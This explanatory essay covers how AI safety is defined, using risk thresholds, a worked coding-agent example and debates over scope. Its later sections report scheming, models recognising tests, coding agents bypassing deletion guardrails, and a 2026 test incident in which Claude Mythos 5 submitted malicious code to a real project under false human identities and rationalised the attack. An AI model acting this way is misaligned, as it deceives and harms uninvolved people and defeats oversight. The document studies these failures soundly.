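# When Can an AI System Be Called Safe? Thresholds and the Risks They Must Cover

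## What does it mean to say an AI system is safe?

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists accidents, misuse (fraud, cyberattacks) and loss of human control among the field's concerns. Developers, regulators and customers also want people in the field to judge whether a particular system is safe enough to release or buy.

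Researchers use the word "safe" in different senses. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sorts the definitions given by participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop into three groups. Some participants called a system safe if it stays within a permitted set of states, like a drone that never hits the ceiling. Others called it safe if it withstands an adversary who tampers with its inputs. Others tied safety to whether people can predict what the system will do, so a drone with a perfect record may still count as unsafe if nobody can tell where it will fly next.

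### The vocabulary of risk

Other industries start from a common definition of safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly advise the committees that write technical standards for products as different as helmets and floor coverings. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

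That definition depends on several others. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a frayed cable. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The likelihood depends on how often people come near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the damage. A frayed cable is the same hazard wherever it is, but it poses a much greater risk in a nursery than in a sealed cabinet because children can reach it.

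When the likelihood and severity of a harm both have numbers, engineers often multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of losing $10 million both give an expected loss of $1,000 a year, but a society might accept the risk of the smaller loss and refuse the risk of the larger. Guide 51 therefore asks for a statement of what is acceptable for both likelihood and severity.

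Under the guide's procedure, the designer first identifies the likely users, the intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable. The designer then identifies the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the procedure. To reduce a risk, the designer first changes the design, then adds guards and protective devices, and uses instructions last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions.

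Residual risk is the risk that remains after precautions, and there is always some. Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". A product is safe when its residual risk is no higher than the tolerable level. ISO/IEC say that "safe" is popularly misunderstood to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise standards writers to drop the adjective where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The tolerable level also needs review as technology makes further reductions in risk affordable, so a safe design can become unsafe even if it has not changed.

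Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the definition to AI: "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because the definition refers to use, Habli treats safety as dependent on everything around the algorithm, including other software and hardware, the physical surroundings, the people, and the institution, which may be relying on AI because it is short of staff. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can fool an image classifier, which matters if the classifier helps to steer a car but not if it sorts holiday photographs. Habli also expands harm beyond Guide 51's list to include discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions, though how broadly to define harm is disputed.

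An AI system can do what its makers intended and still be unsafe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI developers for equating safety with meeting the makers' intent. For an automated car, one requirement describes what the car should do, and engineers derive a separate requirement from a risk assessment to prevent a collision.

### Five blanks in a safety claim

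Put together, these definitions give a safety claim a fixed form with five blanks to fill:

Calling an AI system safe means claiming that a specific system, under specific conditions of use, carries a risk of specific harms no higher than a stated level, and that the evidence supports this with a stated degree of confidence.

A safety claim can cover a model, a system or a developer's whole activity, including models that only its own staff use. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models together with other components, such as a chat interface. A content filter is part of the system, so it is not included when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus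 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards on models released this way as relatively easy to remove.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, define what must be safe still more broadly, as the deployed technology together with the people, incentives and approval procedures around it. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They treat good scores on model tests as necessary but insufficient, because accidents can happen even when every component works to specification. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, makes a related criticism of leading developers' own safety policies. Singhal argues that, by the standard of Guide 51, these policies provide security rather than safety, because they keep a model within a boundary the developer set but don't establish whether society would tolerate the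 risk from the whole deployed system. This is right as a point of definition but easy to overstate in practice, and Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk.

Safety claims based on one use of a system have failed in another. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Conditions of use are unusually hard to specify for general-purpose AI. Habli observes that its developers often avoid naming a specific purpose, while the businesses that later adopt it for one often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the risk.

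Crawford (2023), in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, a short essay that also appeared as *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies*, offers a scale of four levels:

1. Nobody can use the technology safely. The most dangerous pathogens arguably belong here.
2. It is safe only in very careful hands, like a commercial airliner.
3. It is safe unless someone uses it recklessly or maliciously, like a car.
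4. Nobody can cause serious harm with it, which covers anything that passengers may take onto a plane.

Each level applies to a particular use within a system of law and custom. For example, taking a prescription drug is level 3, while prescribing it is level 2. If AI is at level 2 or 3, a person thinking of trained professionals can rightly call it safe, and a person thinking of a malicious user can rightly call it dangerous. Crawford concedes that the scale is oversimplified and that accidents and deliberate misuse might need separate scales.

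Definitions of a safe AI system differ in which harms they cover, and this difference is the easiest to miss. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a safe AI system in its glossary as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. That definition leaves out harms to labour markets and human autonomy, although the report has a chapter on them.

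When someone claims that a level of risk is acceptable, Habli asks to whom it is acceptable and given what else. A hospital that saves money with a diagnostic tool weighs the risk of a missed tumour differently from the patient who might have one, and whether a number can settle their disagreement is a large question. The last element is confidence, because nobody can be certain that a risk is below the acceptable level. Engineers in safety-critical industries often justify their confidence with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. A safety case is useful because it lets critics see the assumptions and challenge them.

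### Loss of control, scheming, misuse and social disruption

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, an office purchasing agent might copy itself to rented servers that its manager cannot reach, then keep placing orders after the manager cancels it. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

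Scheming means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides the evidence, and so appears both law-abiding and unusually good at the job. Scheming can lead to loss of control. It also makes it harder to be confident that a system is safe, because a model that passes a safety test may just be hiding its misbehavior.

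Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing fake message from a victim's bank is misusing it, even if the chatbot works as its designers intended.

Social disruption is harm that arises from many uses of AI together, with no single failure or attacker to blame. Call centers may be an example. Worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. But the Philippine outsourcing industry, which had about 1.9 million workers in 2025, is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, which is typical of harms with so many causes.

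An AI system can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker or a hidden goal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind treats such mistakes as a separate category and expects standard engineering practice, such as testing, to reduce them drastically.

### An invented case: the coding agent

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computers, so their errors take effect directly. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour over six months. In some, coding agents bypassed guardrails against deleting files, and important files were lost. The failure rate cannot be calculated from this count, because people choose which transcripts to post and nobody knows how many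 tasks went well.

In a hypothetical case, a firm sells a coding agent that needs a human engineer's approval before it deletes anything. One customer runs 20,000 tasks a year. Without the approval step, the agent would permanently destroy files once in every 10,000 tasks, at a cost of $50,000 each time, so the customer could expect two losses and $100,000 of damage a year. The approval step catches nine in ten of these errors, which leaves a residual risk of one loss every five years, or $10,000 a year on average. The customer tolerates $25,000 a year, so the agent is safe by that standard.

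Each row of the table changes one blank and leaves the other four alone.

| Blank | The agent is safe | The claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The product, with its approval step | The bare weights, which a buyer can run without the approval step: $100,000 a year |
| Conditions of use | Work on ordinary project files | Work on live billing records, where one loss costs $1 million: $200,000 a year |
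| Harms | Lost files | Lost files plus misuse, such as an intruder who turns the agent on the customer's own network: nobody has estimated this risk |
| Level | $25,000 a year | $5,000 a year, the limit of a more cautious customer |
| Confidence | The customer takes the seller's figures on trust | The customer wants 95% confidence, and the seller has run only 10,000 trial tasks |

The confidence row starts from the customer's limit of $25,000 a year, which allows half a loss per 20,000 tasks, or one in 40,000. Suppose the seller's trial, with the approval step on, produced no losses. If the true rate of loss is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of no losses in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 10,000 tasks without a loss therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above three in 10,000, which is twelve times the customer's limit.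 To show that the rate is within the limit, the seller would need about 120,000 tasks without a loss. Even then, the result holds only if the agent behaves at work as it did in the trial, and a scheming agent might not.

Other changes extend the claim to cases outside the table. If the object is the seller's whole activity, the claim must also cover a stronger, unreleased agent that the seller's own engineers run with the approval step switched off. If the harms include social disruption, the claim must cover the effects on junior programmers whom this customer and thousands of others no longer hire, and an approval step does not help them.

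A safety threshold is a stated limit that a system must meet before anyone calls it safe or releases it. Anyone who proposes one has to say where the limit lies and which harms it covers. A seller and a customer can agree on some details of a safety claim, such as which version, which files and how many trials it covers. The limit and the harms are harder to settle, because they depend on values as well as facts and because many of the people who bear the risk never see the contract.

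## Should the word cover every harm or only catastrophe?

The coding agent's seller and customer could settle on lost files because the customer knew what it wanted to protect. AI researchers don't agree on what "AI safety" covers. Some use it for every harm that AI causes, including biased hiring software and breaches of privacy. Others reserve it for disasters that could kill millions of people or end human control over the future. Their choice affects who gets funding, which experts governments consult, and what the public understands when a company calls a model safe.

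### Three conceptions of the field

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wide use. They compare three conceptions of AI safety, each a rule for deciding whether a research project belongs to the field.

| Conception | What belongs to AI safety | What it leaves out or pushes to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI | Work with another aim, such as justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or new forms of political representation |
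| Catastrophic Conception | Work that deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems | Bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, economic and environmental harm |
| Engineering Conception | Work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are | Philosophical arguments about whether AI systems would seek power, and proposals to license large models |

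Harding and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish a group's manifest concept, the one its members think they use, from its operative concept, the one they apply when sorting real cases. A restaurant owner may sincerely advertise food for everyone but have nothing on the menu for vegetarians. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that many researchers similarly profess the Safety Conception while treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. The Wikipedia entry on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. An influential research agenda from 2021 emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks". This evidence is a collection of quotations, so it shows that prominent people and organisations use the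 narrow concept but not how common it is.

They then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They argue that a good concept should help reduce the harm AI causes and explain what makes the field's typical projects belong together.

They point out that much ordinary safety research has no special link to catastrophe. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model turns inputs into outputs, and that knowledge helps against harms of any size. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained similar text. Defining safety research as work on catastrophe alone would therefore split up closely related work, while limiting it to engineering would exclude the arguments about power-seeking that helped to found the field. A definition broader than the Safety Conception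 would include projects that have nothing to do with harm, leaving the field with nothing to unite it.

To compare how well three conceptions of AI safety serve the goal of reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that follows each one. Under the Safety Conception, funders rank projects only by how much harm they expect each project to prevent. The other two communities also rank projects by expected benefit, but one first discards everything that is not about future catastrophe, and the other discards everything that is not engineering. Discarding projects in advance can only lose good ones. It also encourages gatekeeping, because two teams could run nearly the same experiment on today's models and only the team that added a claim about future systems would count as doing safety research. A company could exploit the narrow meaning by talking about distant catastrophes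 while resisting rules on present harms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that the wide conception would take money away from preventing catastrophe. They reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it would not. They want research on catastrophe and on other harms presented at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

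The result of comparing the three communities is nearly true by definition. A community that may fund any project cannot do worse than one with a shorter list if it can tell which projects prevent the most harm, but often it can't. Suppose a project on hospital software would certainly prevent 200 deaths, and a project on runaway AI would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million, which is worth 1,000 lives on average. If that estimate could be ten times too high, a cautious reviewer may credit the runaway-AI project with only 100 lives and fund the hospital project. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. This gives it an advantage with reviewers regardless of how much harm it prevents, which is some reason to reserve a share of money for preventing catastrophe. Funders can do that in their budgets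 without narrowing the meaning of "safety".

### From a field to a threshold

Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only the boundary of a research field. Applying it to the harms that a safety threshold for one system must count requires a further premise, such as that a threshold should cover every harm the field studies. That premise is doubtful. Toxicologists study all poisons, but the legal limit for lead in drinking water reasonably covers only lead. It would be wrong, however, to call the water safe just because it passed the lead test.

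Google DeepMind has written a safety argument with this narrow scope, arguing that a model cannot scheme well enough to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the argument gives examples of severe harm, including persuasion, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but no formal definition. A related DeepMind paper excludes any harm that happens regularly and leaves the exact line for society to draw. The reviewers expected something more specific, like the patient outcomes in a medical safety case or the injury scales that carmakers use. A developer may reasonably limit its argument to severe harm, but the reviewers' complaint is fair because nobody can check that argument without knowing what counts as severe.

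A narrow scope can also exclude serious harms that fall short of catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, cites a definition of catastrophe that requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A misaligned model, whose goals differ from what people intended, could do $100 million of damage without meeting that definition. The critique also raises the question of who decides which hazards to include if a regulator is to judge the result.

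*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety research treats harm to Black communities, warns that developers' frameworks determine which tests researchers build, so a narrow scope could become the default for all AI evaluation. If so, a narrow threshold would have some of the same effects as a narrow research field. This is a good reason to make somebody responsible for testing for the harms a threshold leaves out, but it doesn't show that every threshold must count them.

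### How the meaning widened

The dispute exists partly because the meaning of "safe" has changed. Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace the change in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* without recommending a definition. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The term now also covers mistreatment of adults at work, online abuse, and single or unintended acts.

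Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the study of accidents and how to prevent them. Its usual definition covers the same harms as Guide 51, with harm to health meaning mainly physical injury and severe psychological damage. They find that AI researchers and governments have since added new kinds of harm (horizontal creep) and milder degrees of harm (vertical creep). The new kinds are systemic injustice, such as software that unfairly refuses loans to one racial group, and existential risk. The milder degrees include anxiety and low mood from heavy use of chatbots or social media. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) would widen the word further by making "affective safety" a separate class for harms to people's emotional lives, including their relationships.

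On Fearnley and Habli's account, people who worry about extinction stretched the word "safety" just as much as people who worry about discrimination. This is a useful reply to anyone who claims the original meaning for their own side, but it is only half convincing. Killing everyone is plainly an injury to human health, so only its scale and cause are new to safety science. Fearnley and Habli are more convincing when they note that existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose the power to shape their future.

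Fearnley and Habli see benefits in a wider meaning of "safety". People who assess more kinds of harm can notice how risks combine, and developers who write safety cases have to say which harms they mean. They also see drawbacks, including disputes within the field. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after an international AI safety summit in 2023 that governments had stretched the concept to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this with asking the US agency for workplace safety to also prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli ask only that researchers and policymakers state which meaning they use.

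### The case for a narrow meaning

Tasioulas and Albergotti worry that a term covering everything cannot guide decisions. An engineer told only to make a medical chatbot safe in every sense cannot tell how many questions it should refuse, because refusing more prevents some dangerous advice but also leaves some patients without help. Fearnley and Habli add that if "safety" covers any good property, a company can present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

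This is a strong objection to a vague word, but a word can cover many harms without being vague. Designers who follow Guide 51 already judge each hazard separately. A longer list of hazards takes more work, but each hazard can still have its own limit. The objection does apply to a single score that combines bias, privacy and mass death, because a developer could then offset a higher chance of catastrophe with better privacy.

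Extreme and irreversible harms also need different evidence. A developer can count how often a chatbot insults its users, fix the problem and count again. It can't learn about extinction this way, because nobody would be left to fix the problem. Counting tasks completed without a disaster doesn't help much either. By the rule used for the coding agent, 95% confidence that a disaster strikes in fewer than one in a billion tasks would require about three billion disaster-free tasks under realistic conditions. The developer has to rely instead on arguments about what the model can do and what would stop it.

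Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the same techniques help against small and large harms. They are right that remedies overlap, since one content filter may block both hate speech and instructions for a bomb. Their reply is less convincing about how much proof each harm requires, because a filter that fails once in a thousand attempts might be good enough for insults but far too weak for weapons instructions. This difference supports separate thresholds with separate standards of evidence, though both can still be called safety thresholds.

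In the online essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares takes the narrow meaning to an extreme. Soares, who posts as So8res, is of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Following his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares counts an AGI as safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

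The bar is deliberately low because So8res expects humanity to destroy itself with AGI on its present course, and thinks the hard part is getting from near-certain death to even odds of survival. The AGI must also be powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else could build a deadly one, since a weak system would leave that danger in place even if it harmed nobody. So8res thinks a team that managed both would already understand most of the problem and could then cut the risk much further without great difficulty.

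The definition makes sense as a milestone for researchers, but it would be a terrible rule for releasing a product. Read literally, it would pass a system that was certain to kill 900 million people. It works only if a system would kill either almost everyone or almost no one. One commenter, David Johnston, asked whose estimate the 50% was, and whether two such systems in parallel worlds would have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people. They would if the two disasters were independent. But if the 50% reflects uncertainty about whether their shared design has a fatal flaw, either both systems have the flaw or neither does, and the chance of two disasters stays at 50%. Anyone who includes a probability in a threshold has to say which of these they mean.

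So8res prefers to speak of "alignment", roughly getting an AI to pursue the goals people want, and thinks "safety" names only one part of the problem. People also hear "safety" as praise for a harmless but useless machine, or as a demand never to take a risk even when the benefits are much larger. The goal is a very good long-term future, and So8res would drop the label "AI safety" if it made researchers forget that.

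Others who also worry about extinction disagree about the word. ThomasW, a commenter, replied that OpenAI had marketed an early chatbot-style model as "alignment" although it did nothing obvious to prevent extinction. He or she argued that "safety" at least makes people think of AI behaving badly, and extinction is then easy to explain as an extreme case. Rob Bensinger, who also replied to the essay, was content to call the whole project "AGI existential safety" and its technical side "AI alignment". He admitted that other researchers already use "alignment" in several senses.

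Replacing "safety" with "alignment" also changes the subject. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* denies both that alignment with human values is part of safety and that meeting the makers' intent is enough to make a system safe. Bensinger's longer phrase avoids the problem by specifying the harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction, uses "existential safety" in the same way and explicitly sets aside other safety and social issues. A one-word qualifier like this gives people who want a narrow subject nearly everything they ask for.

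### What researchers study under the name

The last argument for a narrow meaning is that attention is limited, so everyday harms would crowd out catastrophe. Critics of the narrow meaning fear that a focus on catastrophe would instead lead people to neglect everyday harms. Surveys of published research can partly test both claims.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, chosen from 2,783 candidates, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when an image classifier fails on blurred or unusual pictures. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including AI that resists correction, and contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that the field is much broader than its reputation suggests. They argue that describing it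 as a project against extinction drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. They want a pluralistic conception of AI safety that still includes existential risk.

Their method favours a broad meaning of "safety". They searched for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Including "robust" brings in much ordinary work on accuracy, although they discarded papers that gave no clear safety motive. They also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the writing on extinction appears. The search ended in November 2023, so it missed the later growth of research on AI agents.

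*Whose Safety?*, a newer count, similarly found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) concerned catastrophic risk. This is evidence against the claim that catastrophe has taken over the research, though the count doesn't cover public debate. The study also gives people who worry about present harms reason for concern. It found that 37% of the papers stated no harm and none named Black communities. Most described what a model does, such as answering a forbidden request, without saying who gets hurt.

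Kroll and colleagues argue instead that AI safety ought to focus on harms that are happening now, often to people who are already marginalised. They warn that technical improvements can make these harms worse, for example when a more accurate and less biased image classifier makes surveillance more effective. *Astra* (2026), a white paper on AI risks in India, lists 37 classes of risk in areas such as schools and digital lending, but leaves out catastrophic risks as too speculative for the country at present. A developer could therefore call a system safe because it passed every check on either *Astra*'s list or DeepMind's, even if it failed the other.

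### Separating safety from security

Another way to narrow the word is to ask whether anyone meant to cause the harm. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Their definition of safety covers extinction through misaligned goals but excludes model theft, training-data poisoning, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

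Their main reason is that accidents and attacks call for different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum, so detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may cope well with heavy rain and still have brakes that a hacker can disable.

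Misuse is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. The fraudster with the fake bank message attacks neither the chatbot's data nor its algorithms, so the definition of security does not clearly apply. The harm is intentional, so the definition of safety does not clearly apply either, unless "unintended" means unintended by the developer. Lin and colleagues count avoiding harmful instructions as safety and preventing deliberate misuse as security, but one request can involve both. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids this difficulty by counting malicious use as a safety problem.

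*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats safety as the overall aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes, and security, or protection against attackers, as one means to that aim. Singhal's distinction between what society will tolerate and what a developer permits does not depend on intent.

These distinctions can affect what an institution works on. In 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Singhal reports, refocused it on national security and crime. The institute's earlier account of safety, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, had included biased outputs and influence on democracy.

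It makes sense to have separate teams for safety and security, because the work requires different skills, but separate thresholds are riskier because the losses add up. The coding agent's accidents cost its customer $10,000 a year on average, against a limit of $25,000. Suppose that intruders who hijack the agent destroy another $20,000 worth of files a year. A safety team that counts only accidents would pass the agent, and so would a security team that applied the same limit to attacks. Yet the customer would lose $30,000 a year, more than it agreed to tolerate.

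## How do loss of control, misuse and social disruption differ as safety problems?

The coding agent's accidents and the attacks on it could be added together because both destroyed files. Loss of control, misuse and social disruption can seldom be measured in the same unit. They also need different tests, and different people have to act on the results, so a developer can learn a lot about one and almost nothing about the others.

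| | Loss of control | Misuse | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the danger come from? | The model's own behaviour | A person who wants to do harm | Many ordinary uses together |
| Who might try to defeat the test? | The model | The attacker | Usually nobody |
| What do testers measure? | How often the model oversteps its limits | How much the model helps an attacker, and how often safeguards fail | Changes in a population, such as jobs and pay |
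| Who can reduce the risk? | Whoever builds or runs the model | The developer, and people who protect the likely targets | Governments, employers and developers acting together |
| How soon does harm show? | Perhaps late, if the model conceals it | Usually soon after an attack | Over years |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Only while people can still stop the model | They can cut off access, but not undo most injuries | Partly, and slowly |

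### Loss of control and the problem of recognised tests

A brake pad wears the same way on a test bench as on the road, but a capable AI model may detect that a task looks artificial and behave better because of it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found a similar problem in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a scheming model could behave this way without anyone having planned it.

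This can greatly weaken a test. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. A well-behaved model always passes their test, and a scheming model passes only if it recognises the test, which it does nine times in ten. A pass then lowers the chance of scheming only from 10% to about 9%. Ten passes would lower it to just under 4%, but only if recognising one test didn't make the model more likely to recognise the next. One team's tests often share the same giveaways, and a scheming model that recognises them all will pass them all. Good behaviour then can't help testers tell whether the model is scheming, so a safety case has to rest on other evidence.

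Recognising tests already affects what models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures from safety audits by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In these audits, Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. It linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The complaint is reasonable, because a model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might take more liberties if it thinks no real person can get hurt.

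### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as part of a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into computer networks by having each model try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking in Anthropic's general-release models were off.

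UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, a model acted without permission against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

A news report, Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), gives Anthropic's account of one especially serious run. The instructions had mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Mythos 5 tried approaches within the rules, failed, and turned to a software project whose developers had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code and posed as a human when it wrote to the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts. After an outside developer warned them about the code, the model used another false identity to vouch for it. The maintainers never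 accepted the code, and Mythos 5 was still pressing them when it used up its computing budget. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that AISI found no real-world harm.

In its reasoning, the model had called its targets "personas", so it might have mistakenly believed they were not real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study for AISI. When a task grows too long for a model to handle at once, software replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could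 not harm anyone.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications in place. (The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing.) But when they asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take it.

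Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument the model made, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lack the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

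Bot Mutiny reports that the timing of a warning mattered in Anthropic's own replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. These figures fit AISI's results, because AISI's replays began when the model already had its malicious code ready. They suggest that a safeguard has to act before a model commits to a harmful plan.

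The incident does not meet the earlier definitions of scheming or loss of control. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainers, but it seems to have been pursuing the task that AISI had set, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The incident is still good evidence that ordinary safety tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also launched its attack despite having achieved the best result so far on an outside test of how well models resist prompt injection attacks.

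Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they noted the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
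| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, never attacked, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. Opus 5.5 held back because an attack would be wrong, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

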